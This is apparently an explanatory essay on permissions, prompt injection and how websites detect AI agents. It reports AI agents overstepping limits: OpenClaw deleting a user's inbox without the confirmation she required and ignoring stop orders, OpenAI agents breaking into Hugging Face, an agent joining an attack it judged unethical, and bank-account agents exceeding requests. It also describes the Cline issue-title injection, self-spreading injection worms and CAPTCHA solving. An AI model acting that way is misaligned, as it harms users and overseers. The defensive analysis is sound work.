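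*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) models systems as graphs in which every point is an active program. Program *p* can acquire a right over *q* if and only if some program already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects that program to *p*. The arrows can point in either direction.

Suppose a planning agent may grant permissions to a worker agent but can't take any from it. The worker can read a customer file and the planner can't. They can get around this in four steps:

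1. The planner creates a shared folder over which it has both the take and grant rights.
2. It gives the worker the grant right over the folder.
3. The worker grants the folder its permission to read the customer file.
4. The planner takes that permission from the folder.

A connection that was meant to carry permissions one way now carries them both ways. The proof consists of this trick and the fact that no rule can connect two groups of programs that had no chain between them, because each rule works only along existing connections.

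To test whether a right can spread, software therefore only has to start at *p* and follow the chains outward. It visits each point and arrow once, so a system with 1,000 points and 5,000 arrows takes about 6,000 steps. The test needs extra conditions for systems that also contain passive files, but Snyder reports that the time it takes still grows in proportion to the system's size. An operator whose system followed these rules could test every proposed grant before making it.

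The test assumes that everyone who could help spread a right will do so. Snyder relaxed this assumption. He worked out when a right can be *stolen*, meaning that its original owners never hand it over, although someone may still trick them into helping in other ways. He also calculated the smallest number of participants a transfer needs. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, suggest using that number to estimate how likely a transfer is, since a large group of conspirators is harder to recruit than a small one. This is sensible for employees, but needing many participants is less of a safeguard with agents, because ten copies of one model that read the same message may all cooperate for the same reason.

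Bishop and Snyder also point out that information can spread without any change in permissions. For example, suppose Charlie can read a file that Baker can't, and both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox and Baker reads the copy. Baker never gets permission to read the original, so an audit of permissions would show nothing unusual. The copy may be inaccurate or out of date, but neither matters much if the file contains a password. They extended the model to cover such copying, and testing whether information can spread this way also takes linear time.

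### The confused deputy

Charlie may pass on access deliberately, but a program can also do so by accident because it can't determine whose permission it is using. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Customers could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it for debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

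Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics with Tymshare's permission and debugging output with the customer's, but it could not specify to the operating system which permission to use. Its code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added a permission for an unrelated purpose.

Hardy's remedy is capability-based security, which Peterson and colleagues later proposed for safety against AGI. The customer would give the compiler a token instead of a file name, and the token would both identify the file and permit writing to it. Customers would have no token for the billing file, so they couldn't direct debugging output to it. The compiler would have a separate token for the statistics file and would use it only for statistics.

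### Prompt injection

An agent that reads a stranger's email is in a similar position to the compiler. It holds its owner's permissions and receives text from people who lack them, any of whom can attempt a prompt injection.

Hardy's remedy of separate tokens doesn't transfer directly to language models. The compiler's code determines which token it uses for which purpose, and a customer's input can't change the code. A language model's actions depend on both the owner's instructions and the stranger's text, so even with separate tokens for the mailbox and the file store, it can still use either one at the stranger's request. Something outside the model has to track whose request each action serves.

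*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that an agent prove cryptographically that each request satisfies the policy, since a valid login doesn't establish that. The paper leaves open how to ensure that the agent then carries out the action it proved was permitted. And if the policy lets the agent forward email, a request to forward email could pass the check even if text written by a stranger prompted it.

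An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, shows how one piece of text can lead to much wider access. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing a report. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed one whose title looked like a performance note but contained an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into Cline's official release. Thousands of computers ended up with an unrequested copy of OpenClaw, another AI agent, with full access to the system.

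The attacker began with a permission that every GitHub user has. The sorting agent had access to the development system, the development system could publish releases, and the releases ran on customers' computers. Each of these connections had a legitimate purpose. The attack needed ordinary software flaws as well as the injection.

Software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal private data through an agent: access to the data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, which is why Cloudflare's Agent Access Model closes outside routes once protected data arrives. Removing one is difficult for a personal assistant because a mailbox provides all three. It contains private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail to anyone.

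Injected text can also spread from one agent to the next. Green writes that OpenAI learned in the summer of 2026 that its agents obey "whoever manages to get text in front of them". During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent judged the attack clearly unethical but joined in after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying injections, though Green had not seen this happen outside tests. He expects such a worm to eventually hit even Meta's Muse, which keeps credentials away from its model. The worm wouldn't need the credentials if it could get the agent to send messages the agent is allowed to send.

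### How much a partial defence is worth

A worm's spread depends on the share of agents that follow its instructions. If each hijacked agent writes to 20 others and 10% of them comply, each hijacks two more, and the tenth generation contains 1,024. If training reduced the share to 4%, each would hijack 0.8 on average and the worm would die out, so a defence could stop the spread even if it sometimes failed.

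The same defence would be much less effective against an attacker with one target. Suppose an agent resists 99% of injections and the attacker sends it 300 differently worded emails. If each email has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, because one model tends to fail in similar ways, but an attacker can also learn from those patterns. A success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor measure of the danger from someone who keeps changing the wording.

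A defence can also reduce successful attacks by making the agent less useful, since an agent that refuses every request is never hijacked. Zhou and Zhang point to AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that separately scores whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds. A fair comparison needs both scores, with and without the defence.

A defence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as AgentCrypt's wrapper, avoids the problem of repeated attempts, but it prevents only what its rules describe.

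Even when an agent behaves perfectly in a test, its behavior doesn't show everything it could have accessed. It may finish a hundred tasks without opening the file store, which it could have opened at any time. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend examining which unauthorized actions remained possible, as well as what the agent did.

### Exposed credentials and the OpenClaw cases

Calculating what an agent can reach requires a list of where credentials are, and hardly any organisation has a complete one. In the theft through the programming tool Nx, malicious software collected about 2.2 credentials per computer it reached, which gives some idea of what an ordinary developer's computer holds. That figure includes only the credentials the software found.

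OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, can bring many more credentials together. It runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for instructions. Krebs on Security describes it as most useful when it can run programs and has complete access to the user's digital life, including email, calendar and chat apps.

Some users had left the control page for their OpenClaw agents open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found that a badly configured page let outsiders read every credential the agent used. They could also read months of private messages from every connected service, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and change what the owner saw. Anyone who found such a page could therefore reach whatever the agent could, without needing a credential of their own.

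O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed pages in a quick search. Calculating the rate of exposure would require knowing how many people were running OpenClaw. For example, 500 exposed pages would be 5% of 10,000 installations but 0.05% of a million.

An agent with broad access can do damage even without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her inbox without doing so. Her messages ordering it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer it was running on. Willison's rule doesn't cover this danger, because deleting email requires neither a stranger's text nor an outside connection. A credential that allowed the agent to read mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss.

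Yue's account shows that telling an agent to ask first is no substitute for a permission that requires it to ask. But the account describes a single failure, and nobody has published how often OpenClaw fails this way.

Attackers can also use AI to work out which systems they can reach with stolen credentials. Amazon described a Russian-speaking hacker with little apparent skill who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries in five weeks. The hacker looked for management pages open to the internet and weak passwords with no second login step. In one case, the hacker gave an AI service a victim's complete network layout, including working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining systems.

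Amazon also found that the hacker moved on when a network was well protected. Strong passwords and a second login step were apparently enough to deter this attacker, though someone targeting a particular network might have persisted.

### Rules about where data may go

Access control usually decides who may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. *Information-flow rules* attach restrictions to the data itself, and these stay with the data as a program uses it. Only people who may read every record behind a summary may read the summary, as with AgentCrypt's answers. A request to email the summary to someone who may read only half of the records fails.

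A second kind of label records how far a piece of data can be trusted. A system using these labels might let text from a stranger's email supply the date for a calendar entry but not the account number for a payment. The labels keep the authority of different sources separate, which Hardy's compiler had no way to do.

Such rules can reduce an agent's reach even where it can read a credential. In the mailbox example, the agent could still see the reset link, but a rule could forbid it from using anything found in email to log in elsewhere. The calculation would then add the file store only if the agent were also allowed to use the link on the login page. The rule forbids this, so the reach would stay at one.

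Zhou and Zhang survey several systems of this kind. CaMeL separates planning from the processing of untrusted data. One part writes the plan, and an interpreter made of ordinary software tracks which values each result depends on and checks the policy before every tool call. Fides tracks labels for the secrecy and trustworthiness of data throughout the agent's work. A multi-agent version of CaMeL passes instructions and data through separate channels, so data from one agent's tools never enters the next agent's planning instructions. This separation would remove one of the routes a worm needs to spread.

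The strongest guarantee in the survey comes from the LLMbda calculus, a mathematical description of agents, their conversations and the code they generate. It has machine-checked proofs of *noninterference*, a property that limits how far a change in protected data can affect what an outsider observes. If the outsider would see the same messages whether a salary was $50,000 or $90,000, the messages can't reveal which salary is correct. If the real system matches the mathematical one, the proof holds for every wording an attacker might try, whereas a filter with a 99% success rate would still miss some attacks.

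Zhou and Zhang describe several ways in which checks on an agent's data may fail. The labels on the data have to be accurate, and software has to track where each piece of data came from. If nobody has marked reset links as credentials, a rule about credentials won't stop the agent from using one. All data leaving the system also has to pass through the checks. A tool can begin sending data to another company without any change to its name or inputs, and checks that rely on the old description of the tool will then let the data through.

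A rule can also go unenforced when each component works correctly. Suppose a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this exactly. If the system then issues the agent a general permission to send mail, the mail service will accept a message to Bob because the permission is valid. Zhou and Zhang state mathematically that the credentials and checks must allow only what the policy allows. Software can test this condition only when the policy and the tools' effects are written in a sufficiently simple formal language, and when no route avoids the checks. As with the 1976 result, the rules have to be limited before anyone can verify them.

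Useful work also requires exceptions, because a report based on confidential records is useless if it can never leave the system. Somebody has to write rules for releasing restricted data and for letting less trusted data influence decisions. Restricting an answer's format doesn't make it safe to rely on. If an agent asks whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no", a one-bit reply can still lead the agent to send the whole document outside the company. The system has to check that whoever answered had the authority to approve the release.

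When the rules block an agent's first plan, it may find another that doesn't need an exception. One system in the survey, Prudentia, shows the agent the policies and labels while it plans, so that it asks for approval less often. For example, an agent that can analyse records on the company's own computers doesn't need permission to send them to an outside service. But if only the outside service can do the analysis, a person still has to decide whether to release the records. Withdrawing permission later would stop further transfers but couldn't recover records the service had already received.

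## How websites try to tell agents from people

An operator can restrict its own agent, but a shop or bank on the open web also gets visits from agents that strangers run. The site can't inspect those agents' credentials or network settings. Cloudflare's post *봇과 인간의 비교를 넘어서기* (roughly, "Beyond comparing bots and humans") explains that a server sees only the requests it receives, not who is behind them.

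Websites mostly use checks designed to catch fraud and crawlers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. A personal agent that shops for one customer does not closely resemble either. The hardest kind to recognise is an *undeclared agent*, which uses an ordinary browser session and gives the website no verifiable sign that it is an agent.

### The robots.txt file

The weakest check is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that bots should not visit. A rule can cover all bots or name one, such as OpenAI's crawler GPTBot. Compliance is voluntary, and a bot that ignores the file still gets the page because the server doesn't check robots.txt before sending it. The file places no burden on honest visitors, but it doesn't help the owner identify who is visiting. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people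 are trying to use as a licensing system.

Website owners have increasingly set rules against AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt*, such rules barely existed in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text in the web collections that researchers examined, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how well bots obey robots.txt. When a site forbids every page, an obedient bot should fetch only the robots.txt file, so each bot's score was the share of its visits that went to that file. A perfectly obedient bot would score 1, and one that fetched the file twice and eight other pages would score 0.2. Crawlers for search-engine optimisation companies obeyed most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. Compliance varied widely between individual bots and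 fell as the rules tightened from a request to slow down to a complete ban.

Figures on bot compliance are hard to interpret because researchers can count only the bots they recognise. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier work that found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some of the violations to impostors using another bot's name. Those impostors make a well-behaved company look worse than it is. A crawler that poses as an ordinary browser can make its operator look better than it is, because the crawler may never be counted.

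OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have agreed to support a shared robots.txt signal that a site's content should not be used for training, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are joining forces*. The signal may help publishers, but it doesn't cover agents that visit a site to do something like book a table. Ordinary browsers never check robots.txt, so a developer who regards an agent as the customer's browser may see no reason for the agent to check it.

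### Browser names and network addresses

A web request normally includes a *user-agent* line that gives the browser's name and version. The program sending the request writes this line and can put anything in it, so sites compare it with the network address the request came from. Akamai, which sells bot-detection software, says most well-known bots give their names and use predictable addresses, but describes recognising them as guesswork that takes constant maintenance.

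The comparison works well when a bot's operator wants recognition. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, describes a visitor to his site that gave its name as Bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler. He entered its address into Microsoft's verification tool, which confirmed the claim. (He first had to solve what he called a particularly taxing puzzle to prove that he was human.)

The study's main subject, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, but another line in the same request listed Linux as its operating system. A site might treat the mismatch as a clue that the visitor is an agent, but it would be a poor reason to turn away a customer.

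An IP address can show that a request came from a data centre, and few people shop from data centres. It doesn't help identify an agent that runs on the customer's own laptop and shares their home connection. The check also hurts honest visitors who use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends many people's traffic through shared addresses. According to Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, many websites block VPN traffic entirely because so much abuse is mixed in with it.

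### Scoring behaviour

A site can also watch what a visitor does. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists some signs of an agent, including artificial mouse movements, forms filled in instantly and traces of the browser extensions through which some agents work. Software combines such signs into a score that estimates how likely the visitor is to be a program, and the site blocks or challenges visitors whose score is too high.

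Even accurate detection software can inconvenience many people. Suppose a shop has 100,000 sessions a day, 2,000 of them by agents, and its software flags 90% of agents and 1% of people. It flags 1,800 agents and 980 people, so more than a third of the visitors it stops are human. A stricter threshold would catch more agents but also more people. People who browse in unusual ways, such as blind customers who use screen readers, are especially likely to be flagged.

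In autumn 2026 this kind of defence also stopped agents that sites had meant to admit. Meta had signed an agreement with Walmart to let its agent Muse shop there, but users still had trouble completing purchases. According to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Walmart said it had not intended its human-verification checks to stop Muse. The property site Zillow acknowledged that its anti-scraping defences sometimes block agents it permits. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026) reports, based on users' Reddit posts, that Google had blocked some accounts that used Muse, citing "suspicious activity".

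These incidents show that behavioural checks catch some agents but can't tell welcome agents from unwelcome ones, since a reseller's program and a customer's assistant may fill in a form equally fast. Cloudflare's post makes the more general point that some bots are welcome on a site and some people are not, so knowing whether a visitor is a bot or a person often isn't enough to decide how to treat it.

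Security companies disagree about how visible the newest agents are. Maynard, a security strategist at Akamai, writes that the agents' software looks like a browser but their behaviour looks automated. OpenAI's Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, are agents that can work for days without step-by-step direction. Fingerprint's *How to Detect ChatGPT Dots* says they don't show the warning signs that most bot detection depends on, because they use a real browser. Both companies sell detection software, so both have reason to stress how difficult detection is. Both may also be right, since an agent using a real browser can still move from page to page in an odd way.

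Sometimes a site can prevent unwanted behaviour without knowing whether a visitor is an agent or a person. According to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access*, reporters at The Verge found that Muse could stop other buyers from purchasing products on The RealReal, a secondhand fashion site, by repeatedly adding them to a cart. The RealReal updated its bot defences, but a limit on how long anyone may hold an item would also stop people from doing this.

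### Puzzles meant for people

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for a person and hard for a program, such as picking out every photograph that contains a bus. Sites often show one to visitors whose behaviour looks suspicious.

Agents did poorly on CAPTCHA puzzles in early 2025. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) gave browser agents one attempt at each of 20 types of puzzle. People solved 93.3% on average, and even the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, fell well short of that. The most expensive agent in the test cost $94.60 to run and solved 5%.

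Later results are better. In December 2025 *AgentBay* (2025) reported that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 36% of its attempts. In June 2026 *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten families of puzzles. On plain web pages Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, although it made mistakes when it had to click icons in order or rearrange a board. On pages with added distractions, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.4%. It solved five of the ten families every time but succeeded at icon selection only about 22% of the time.

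These tests used different puzzles, so they don't measure a trend precisely. They may also understate what current agents can do, because Fingerprint lists GPT-6 Astra among the models behind Dots, and that model is newer than any in the June results.

The average matters less than which puzzle the site uses and how many attempts it allows. If each attempt is independent, an agent with a 70.4% success rate has a 97% chance of solving at least one of three puzzles, and an agent with a 22% success rate has about a 53% chance. A site could therefore get more protection by using only the puzzles that agents find hardest, at least until newer models can solve them. But people have to solve those puzzles too, and even in *Open CaptchaWorld* they failed about one puzzle in 15.

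The agent also doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself. OpenAI designed an earlier browsing agent to ask its user before entering login details or responding to a CAPTCHA. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a user can take control when the agent gets stuck. If the user solves the puzzle and hands control back, the site has correctly detected a person, but that person was in control only while solving it.

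### A signed request

A site can let agents prove where they come from instead of looking for signs that a visitor is automated. Under *Web Bot Auth*, the agent's software signs each request, and any site can check the signature with a public key that the agent's operator publishes on its own website.

Willison recorded a complete example in August 2025, when he asked ChatGPT agent to open a test page on his site. Three lines in the request dealt with the signature. One named ChatGPT's website as the signer, one listed what the signature covered, and one held the signature itself. A site that receives such a request can check it as follows:

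1. It fetches OpenAI's list of public keys and picks the one that the request identifies.
2. It assembles the covered items from the request it received. In Willison's example these were the site's name, the type of request, the page's path and the name of the signer, along with details such as the times of creation and expiry.
3. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches those items. If someone had changed the path to another page on the way, the check would fail.
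4. It checks the time. This signature expired 3,600 seconds after its creation. It also contained a random value, which a site can remember so as to refuse a second use within the hour.

A valid signature shows that whoever holds OpenAI's private key signed a request for that page. It's far stronger evidence than a browser name, which anyone can copy. People who browse for themselves don't have to do anything.

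But the items covered by the signature don't include the request's purpose or the user's identity. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. If one user asks the agent to buy a pair of trainers and another asks it to buy every pair in a popular size, both requests for the product page could carry equally valid signatures from OpenAI. An agent acting against its user because of a prompt injection could also send a request with a valid signature.

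Other schemes add information about the user. According to Akamai, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol gives the shop the user's identity and payment details, and a protocol from the payment company Skyfire links an agent to the party it represents. A shop could then hold a particular customer responsible, or notice that one customer has sent 50 agents, but it still wouldn't know whether an agent was doing what the customer had asked.

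An unsigned request doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent it, because people's browsers don't sign their requests and neither do many agents. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the shop's 100,000 sessions belong to agents. If half of those agent sessions are signed, the shop can identify those 1,000 with near certainty. The other 1,000 are mixed in with 98,000 sessions from people, so an unsigned session has about a 1% chance of belonging to an agent, compared with 2% for a session chosen at random.

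### Agents that do not sign

Websites can more easily admit or block an agent that signs its traffic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site owners can let its signed traffic through, and they can use the same controls to block it. An agent's operator therefore has a reason to sign only on sites that admit agents.

A Dot signs its requests when it browses from OpenAI's cloud. According to Maynard, it doesn't sign them when it works through the customer's own computer, and OpenAI advises customers whose Dot is blocked in the cloud to have it try that computer instead. A shop that refuses signed Dots may then receive unsigned requests from the same agent for the same task.

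Some companies have accepted signing more readily than others. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists OpenAI, Amazon's AgentCore, Browserbase and Manus as partners in one scheme for recognising authorised agents. Meta acquired Manus in 2025, but Maynard writes that Meta's own Muse and a rival called Instinct visit websites without identifying themselves.

One of Amazon's main complaints about Muse, Meta's AI agent, was that it didn't identify itself. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's store. Meta didn't, and Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon called Muse an "unauthorized AI agent" in a message to customers who sent it to the store.

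Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon also accused Muse of appearing to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says stored passwords stay hidden from Muse, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. If true, that would answer the complaint about credentials, but Amazon would still have no reliable way to tell which orders a person had placed.

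Amazon evidently recognised at least some of Muse's visits, since it could show the message. Websites can therefore sometimes detect an agent that doesn't declare itself. Muse is probably easier to spot than an agent on a customer's laptop because it runs on machines in Meta's cloud, but Amazon hasn't explained its method, and nobody outside the company knows how many visits it misses.

eBay's experience was less clear-cut. A user who had relied on Muse for a daily list of watches found in November that it could no longer read eBay's listings. When The Verge tried other searches, access was inconsistent, and The Paypers reports that Muse sometimes sent users to other sites that mirrored the listings. eBay said it had not imposed a blanket ban and didn't explain why Muse had lost access.

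Meta argues that rejecting a personal agent means rejecting the customer behind it. That fairly describes the customer's experience, but it doesn't explain why the agent should conceal what it is. A shop might welcome the customer and still want to limit how many items software can reserve in a minute. Meta seems to have accepted part of this objection, since National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that the company is developing Poppy, a protocol that would signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

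### Inside a customer's session

Websites have more trouble telling agents from people once an agent has logged in. After a login, a website gives the browser a *session cookie*, a kind of login token, and treats any software that sends the cookie as if it were the customer.

In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user enters a password, and a security code if the site requires one, in a form that hides the password from the model. The agent then continues in the signed-in session and can reuse it for later tasks until it expires. The security code confirms only that the real customer was present at login, and an agent may carry out everything that follows.

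An agent in the customer's own browser is even harder to recognise. OpenAI offers a Chrome extension that can use the customer's existing profile, cookies and signed-in sessions. The agent's requests come from the customer's usual computer and home IP address, in a session that may have begun before the agent took over.

| Where the agent works | What the website can use to recognise it |
|---|---|
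| Operator's cloud, with signed requests | A signature that identifies the operator |
| Operator's cloud, unsigned | An unfamiliar device, a data-centre address and behaviour |
| Customer's own browser | Mostly behaviour |

JPMorgan Chase announced on 13 October 2026 that it would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, and Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab set out similar restrictions three days later. Wells Fargo rewrote its terms so that customers use agents at their own risk, but did not block agents outright. Bank of America requires a person to approve a transfer before money leaves an account, according to Maynard.

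Sources disagree on whether the banks can enforce such rules. National Law Review says a bank's systems can't distinguish an agent with the customer's password from the customer. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites a banking source who told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions of this kind. The two statements may describe different agents. A login from an unfamiliar machine in a data centre is much easier for a bank to notice than an agent that takes over in the customer's own browser.

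Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by Muse and other unauthorised agents to move money. That is a small number for a large brokerage, but without a count of the attempts Schwab missed, it is unclear whether few customers use agents this way or Schwab catches only the obvious ones.

There is also little evidence of harm. Axios reported that some agents inside accounts seemed to go beyond what customers had asked. A bank can see a transfer but usually not the customer's instructions to the agent, so it can't easily check whether the agent exceeded them. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley began blocking agents, although a spokesperson said it had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms.

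Some of the banks' measures don't depend on detecting agents. Citigroup lets customers share their data through approved providers with read-only access, and Schwab is building connections that let an agent look up balances but not move money. Like a task-limited token, these connections restrict the agent whatever it tries to do. Bank of America's approval step also works against an agent that looks exactly like the customer, as long as the agent can't operate whatever the customer uses to give approval.

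A bank has to apply the same limits everywhere it takes instructions, because browser checks don't cover phone calls. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, citing Axios, reports that some agents have also phoned bank call centres.

### Proof that a person stands behind an account

If a site can't tell who is using an account, it can try to make sure that a real person opened it. The simplest way is to ask for an email address or telephone number. TechRadar reports that Reddit plans to require an account to read the site, partly to filter out bots. People who arrive from a search engine would have to give personal information before they could read an answer, and some have complained. An agent that already manages its owner's mailbox could probably receive the confirmation email, so this check limits the number of accounts more than it keeps agents out.

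Banks and some other services ask for proof of identity, such as an identity document and a matching photograph of the customer's face. These checks link an account to a legal identity, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to read a forum, and they exclude people who have no suitable document. The CAPTCHA tests don't measure whether an agent could pass these identity checks.

*Proof of personhood* aims to provide some of the same assurance without revealing who the person is. An issuer would check once that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential, perhaps by examining a passport or scanning part of the body. Websites would see only proof that the person had passed the check.

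Mozilla argues that bots do harm because they operate at scale, so a site needs to know only that a visitor is staying within a reasonable limit. Under its proposal, an organisation that already knows the visitor, such as a VPN company with paying subscribers, could vouch for them by issuing a fixed number of single-use tokens. Visitors would use one token at each site, and those without tokens might have to solve a puzzle.

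The organisation and the website must not be able to combine their records and trace the visitor. A *blind signature* prevents this by letting the issuer sign a number without seeing it. In a toy version, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a number, the issuer raises that number to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33. The remainder should equal the original number.

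Suppose a phone picks 9 as its token and disguises it with a random number, 2. It multiplies 9 by 2³ to get 72, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 6, to the issuer. The issuer signs the 6 and returns 30. The phone divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 15. This is a valid signature on 9, because 15³ is 3,375, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 33. The website sees 9 and 15, neither of which the issuer has seen. Real systems need far larger numbers. Apple devices already use tokens based on a related protocol, Privacy Pass.

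The main objection to all such proofs of personhood is that they show a person once passed a check, not that the person is present now. The holder can lend or sell the credential to someone else, or give it to an agent. When privacy protections stop a site from linking a credential to its holder, the site can't easily notice the transfer. Even without any cheating, a customer may prove that she is a person and then ask an agent to use her account, as the makers of personal agents intend.

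Limiting each person's requests can still restrict large operations. If every credential allowed 100 requests an hour, someone who wanted to make 100,000 an hour would have to rent credentials from 1,000 people, which costs money and may attract attention. That could be enough to stop mass scraping or ticket hoarding. But a personal agent that does one customer's shopping would stay well within the limit, so the limit does almost nothing for a shop that wants no agents at all.

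A site could ask for fresh proof that a person is present at important moments, such as a face scan before each payment. The customer could complete the scan and let the agent continue, as with a CAPTCHA, but a person would at least have a chance to look at the payment.

A more drastic proposal would have the device prove that it runs only approved software, which might exclude programs that operate the browser. Mozilla opposes such schemes, including one called Web Environment Integrity, because they would let a few makers of operating systems and hardware decide which devices and software may use the web. Such a scheme would also need exceptions for screen readers and other accessibility software, and Muse has already used accessibility tools to read private messages.

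## What barriers cost, who gains from them and what the law adds

A barrier can keep an agent out without being unbreakable. A lock that costs $1,000 to pick protects a $200 bicycle, and a website that can't recognise every agent may still make its pages too expensive to copy. But barriers also have drawbacks for the site owners who put them up, and some owners want them for commercial reasons that have little to do with security.

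### When getting past a barrier pays

An operator who cares only about money will try to get past a barrier when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of what lies behind the barrier and *C* is the cost of trying. The data's owner can make success less likely, make the attempt more expensive, or reduce the data's value, for example by deleting old records.

Some costs arise only once, such as the cost of working out how to defeat a site's bot detection. If this fixed cost is *F* and the operator copies *n* records, it adds *F*/*n* to the cost of each record. For example, let *F* be $100,000, which is also roughly what each of July's two main cryptanalysis runs cost.

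| Records copied | Added cost per record |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.10 |

A barrier can deter someone who wants one customer's purchase history but not a data broker who could sell a million histories for $1 each. Even with a 50% chance of success, the broker's expected revenue is $500,000.

An owner can sometimes make an attacker pay for each record instead of paying once for all of them. An attacker can open a whole database by stealing one shared key, but if each customer's records have a separate key that stays on the customer's own device, the attacker has to break into every device. Even at $5 a device, a million records with separate keys would cost $5 million. A small cost per record can therefore deter bulk copying better than a large one-time cost, although it would hardly protect a single very valuable record.

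This calculation applies to operators, but an agent that exceeds its task may ignore it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they used OpenAI's computers for something the company had not asked them to do. A price restrains such an agent only if somebody has capped its spending.

### Making browsers compute

Some sites require visitors to use computing time to gain access, a method called *proof of work*. The site sends the browser a random string of characters. The browser has to find a number that, combined with the string, produces a hash beginning with a set number of zeros. Nobody knows a faster method than trial and error, but the site can check an answer with one calculation.

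Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in 2025, works this way. Its original default required four zeros in hexadecimal notation, which has 16 digits, so a browser needed 16⁴, or 65,536, tries on average. If a processor makes a million tries a second and costs $0.04 an hour, one page takes about 0.07 seconds. A million pages would take about 18 hours and cost about $0.73.

Even that overstates the cost to a crawler that keeps its cookies. Anubis gives a browser that passes the check a cookie that lasts a week by default, so the crawler doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every page.

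Making the puzzle harder would hurt human visitors long before it hurt the crawler's operator. At $0.04 an hour, one cent buys 15 minutes of computation. A site that wanted each page to cost a crawler's operator one cent would have to make a visitor with a similar processor wait 15 minutes, and someone with an old phone wait longer.

Defenders of proof of work reply that it still stops careless crawlers. Many crawlers are simple scripts that download a page without running its code, so they fail however easy the puzzle is. Their operators could switch to real browsers, but a browser uses much more memory and processing time than a script, and this extra load may exceed that of solving the puzzle. An operator copying millions of sites may not bother to switch for a few protected ones.

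This is a good response for a small site that crawlers are overloading. It becomes weaker as more sites install the same program, because a crawler operator can use one workaround on all of them. It doesn't apply to a personal agent that already runs in a real browser and requests only a few pages.

### Advertising, server load and lost customers

For most of the web's history, site owners let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them visitors. In *Your site, your rules*, a post for Cloudflare, Lee and Becker argue that AI companies ended this exchange by taking content and sending no visitors back. An agent that reads a page on its user's behalf causes a similar loss, because the site pays to serve the page and nobody sees the advertising.

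A site that blocks an agent can also lose a customer. In a hypothetical example, each agent visit costs a site two cents in server time and lost advertising. If the site is a shop and one visit in 50 leads to a sale with a $10 profit, the average visit brings in 20 cents. If half of those buyers would visit the site themselves when their agents were blocked, blocking would save the shop two cents a visit but lose it ten cents in profit. A news site that sells nothing would save the same two cents and lose no sales, so it has much more reason to block agents.

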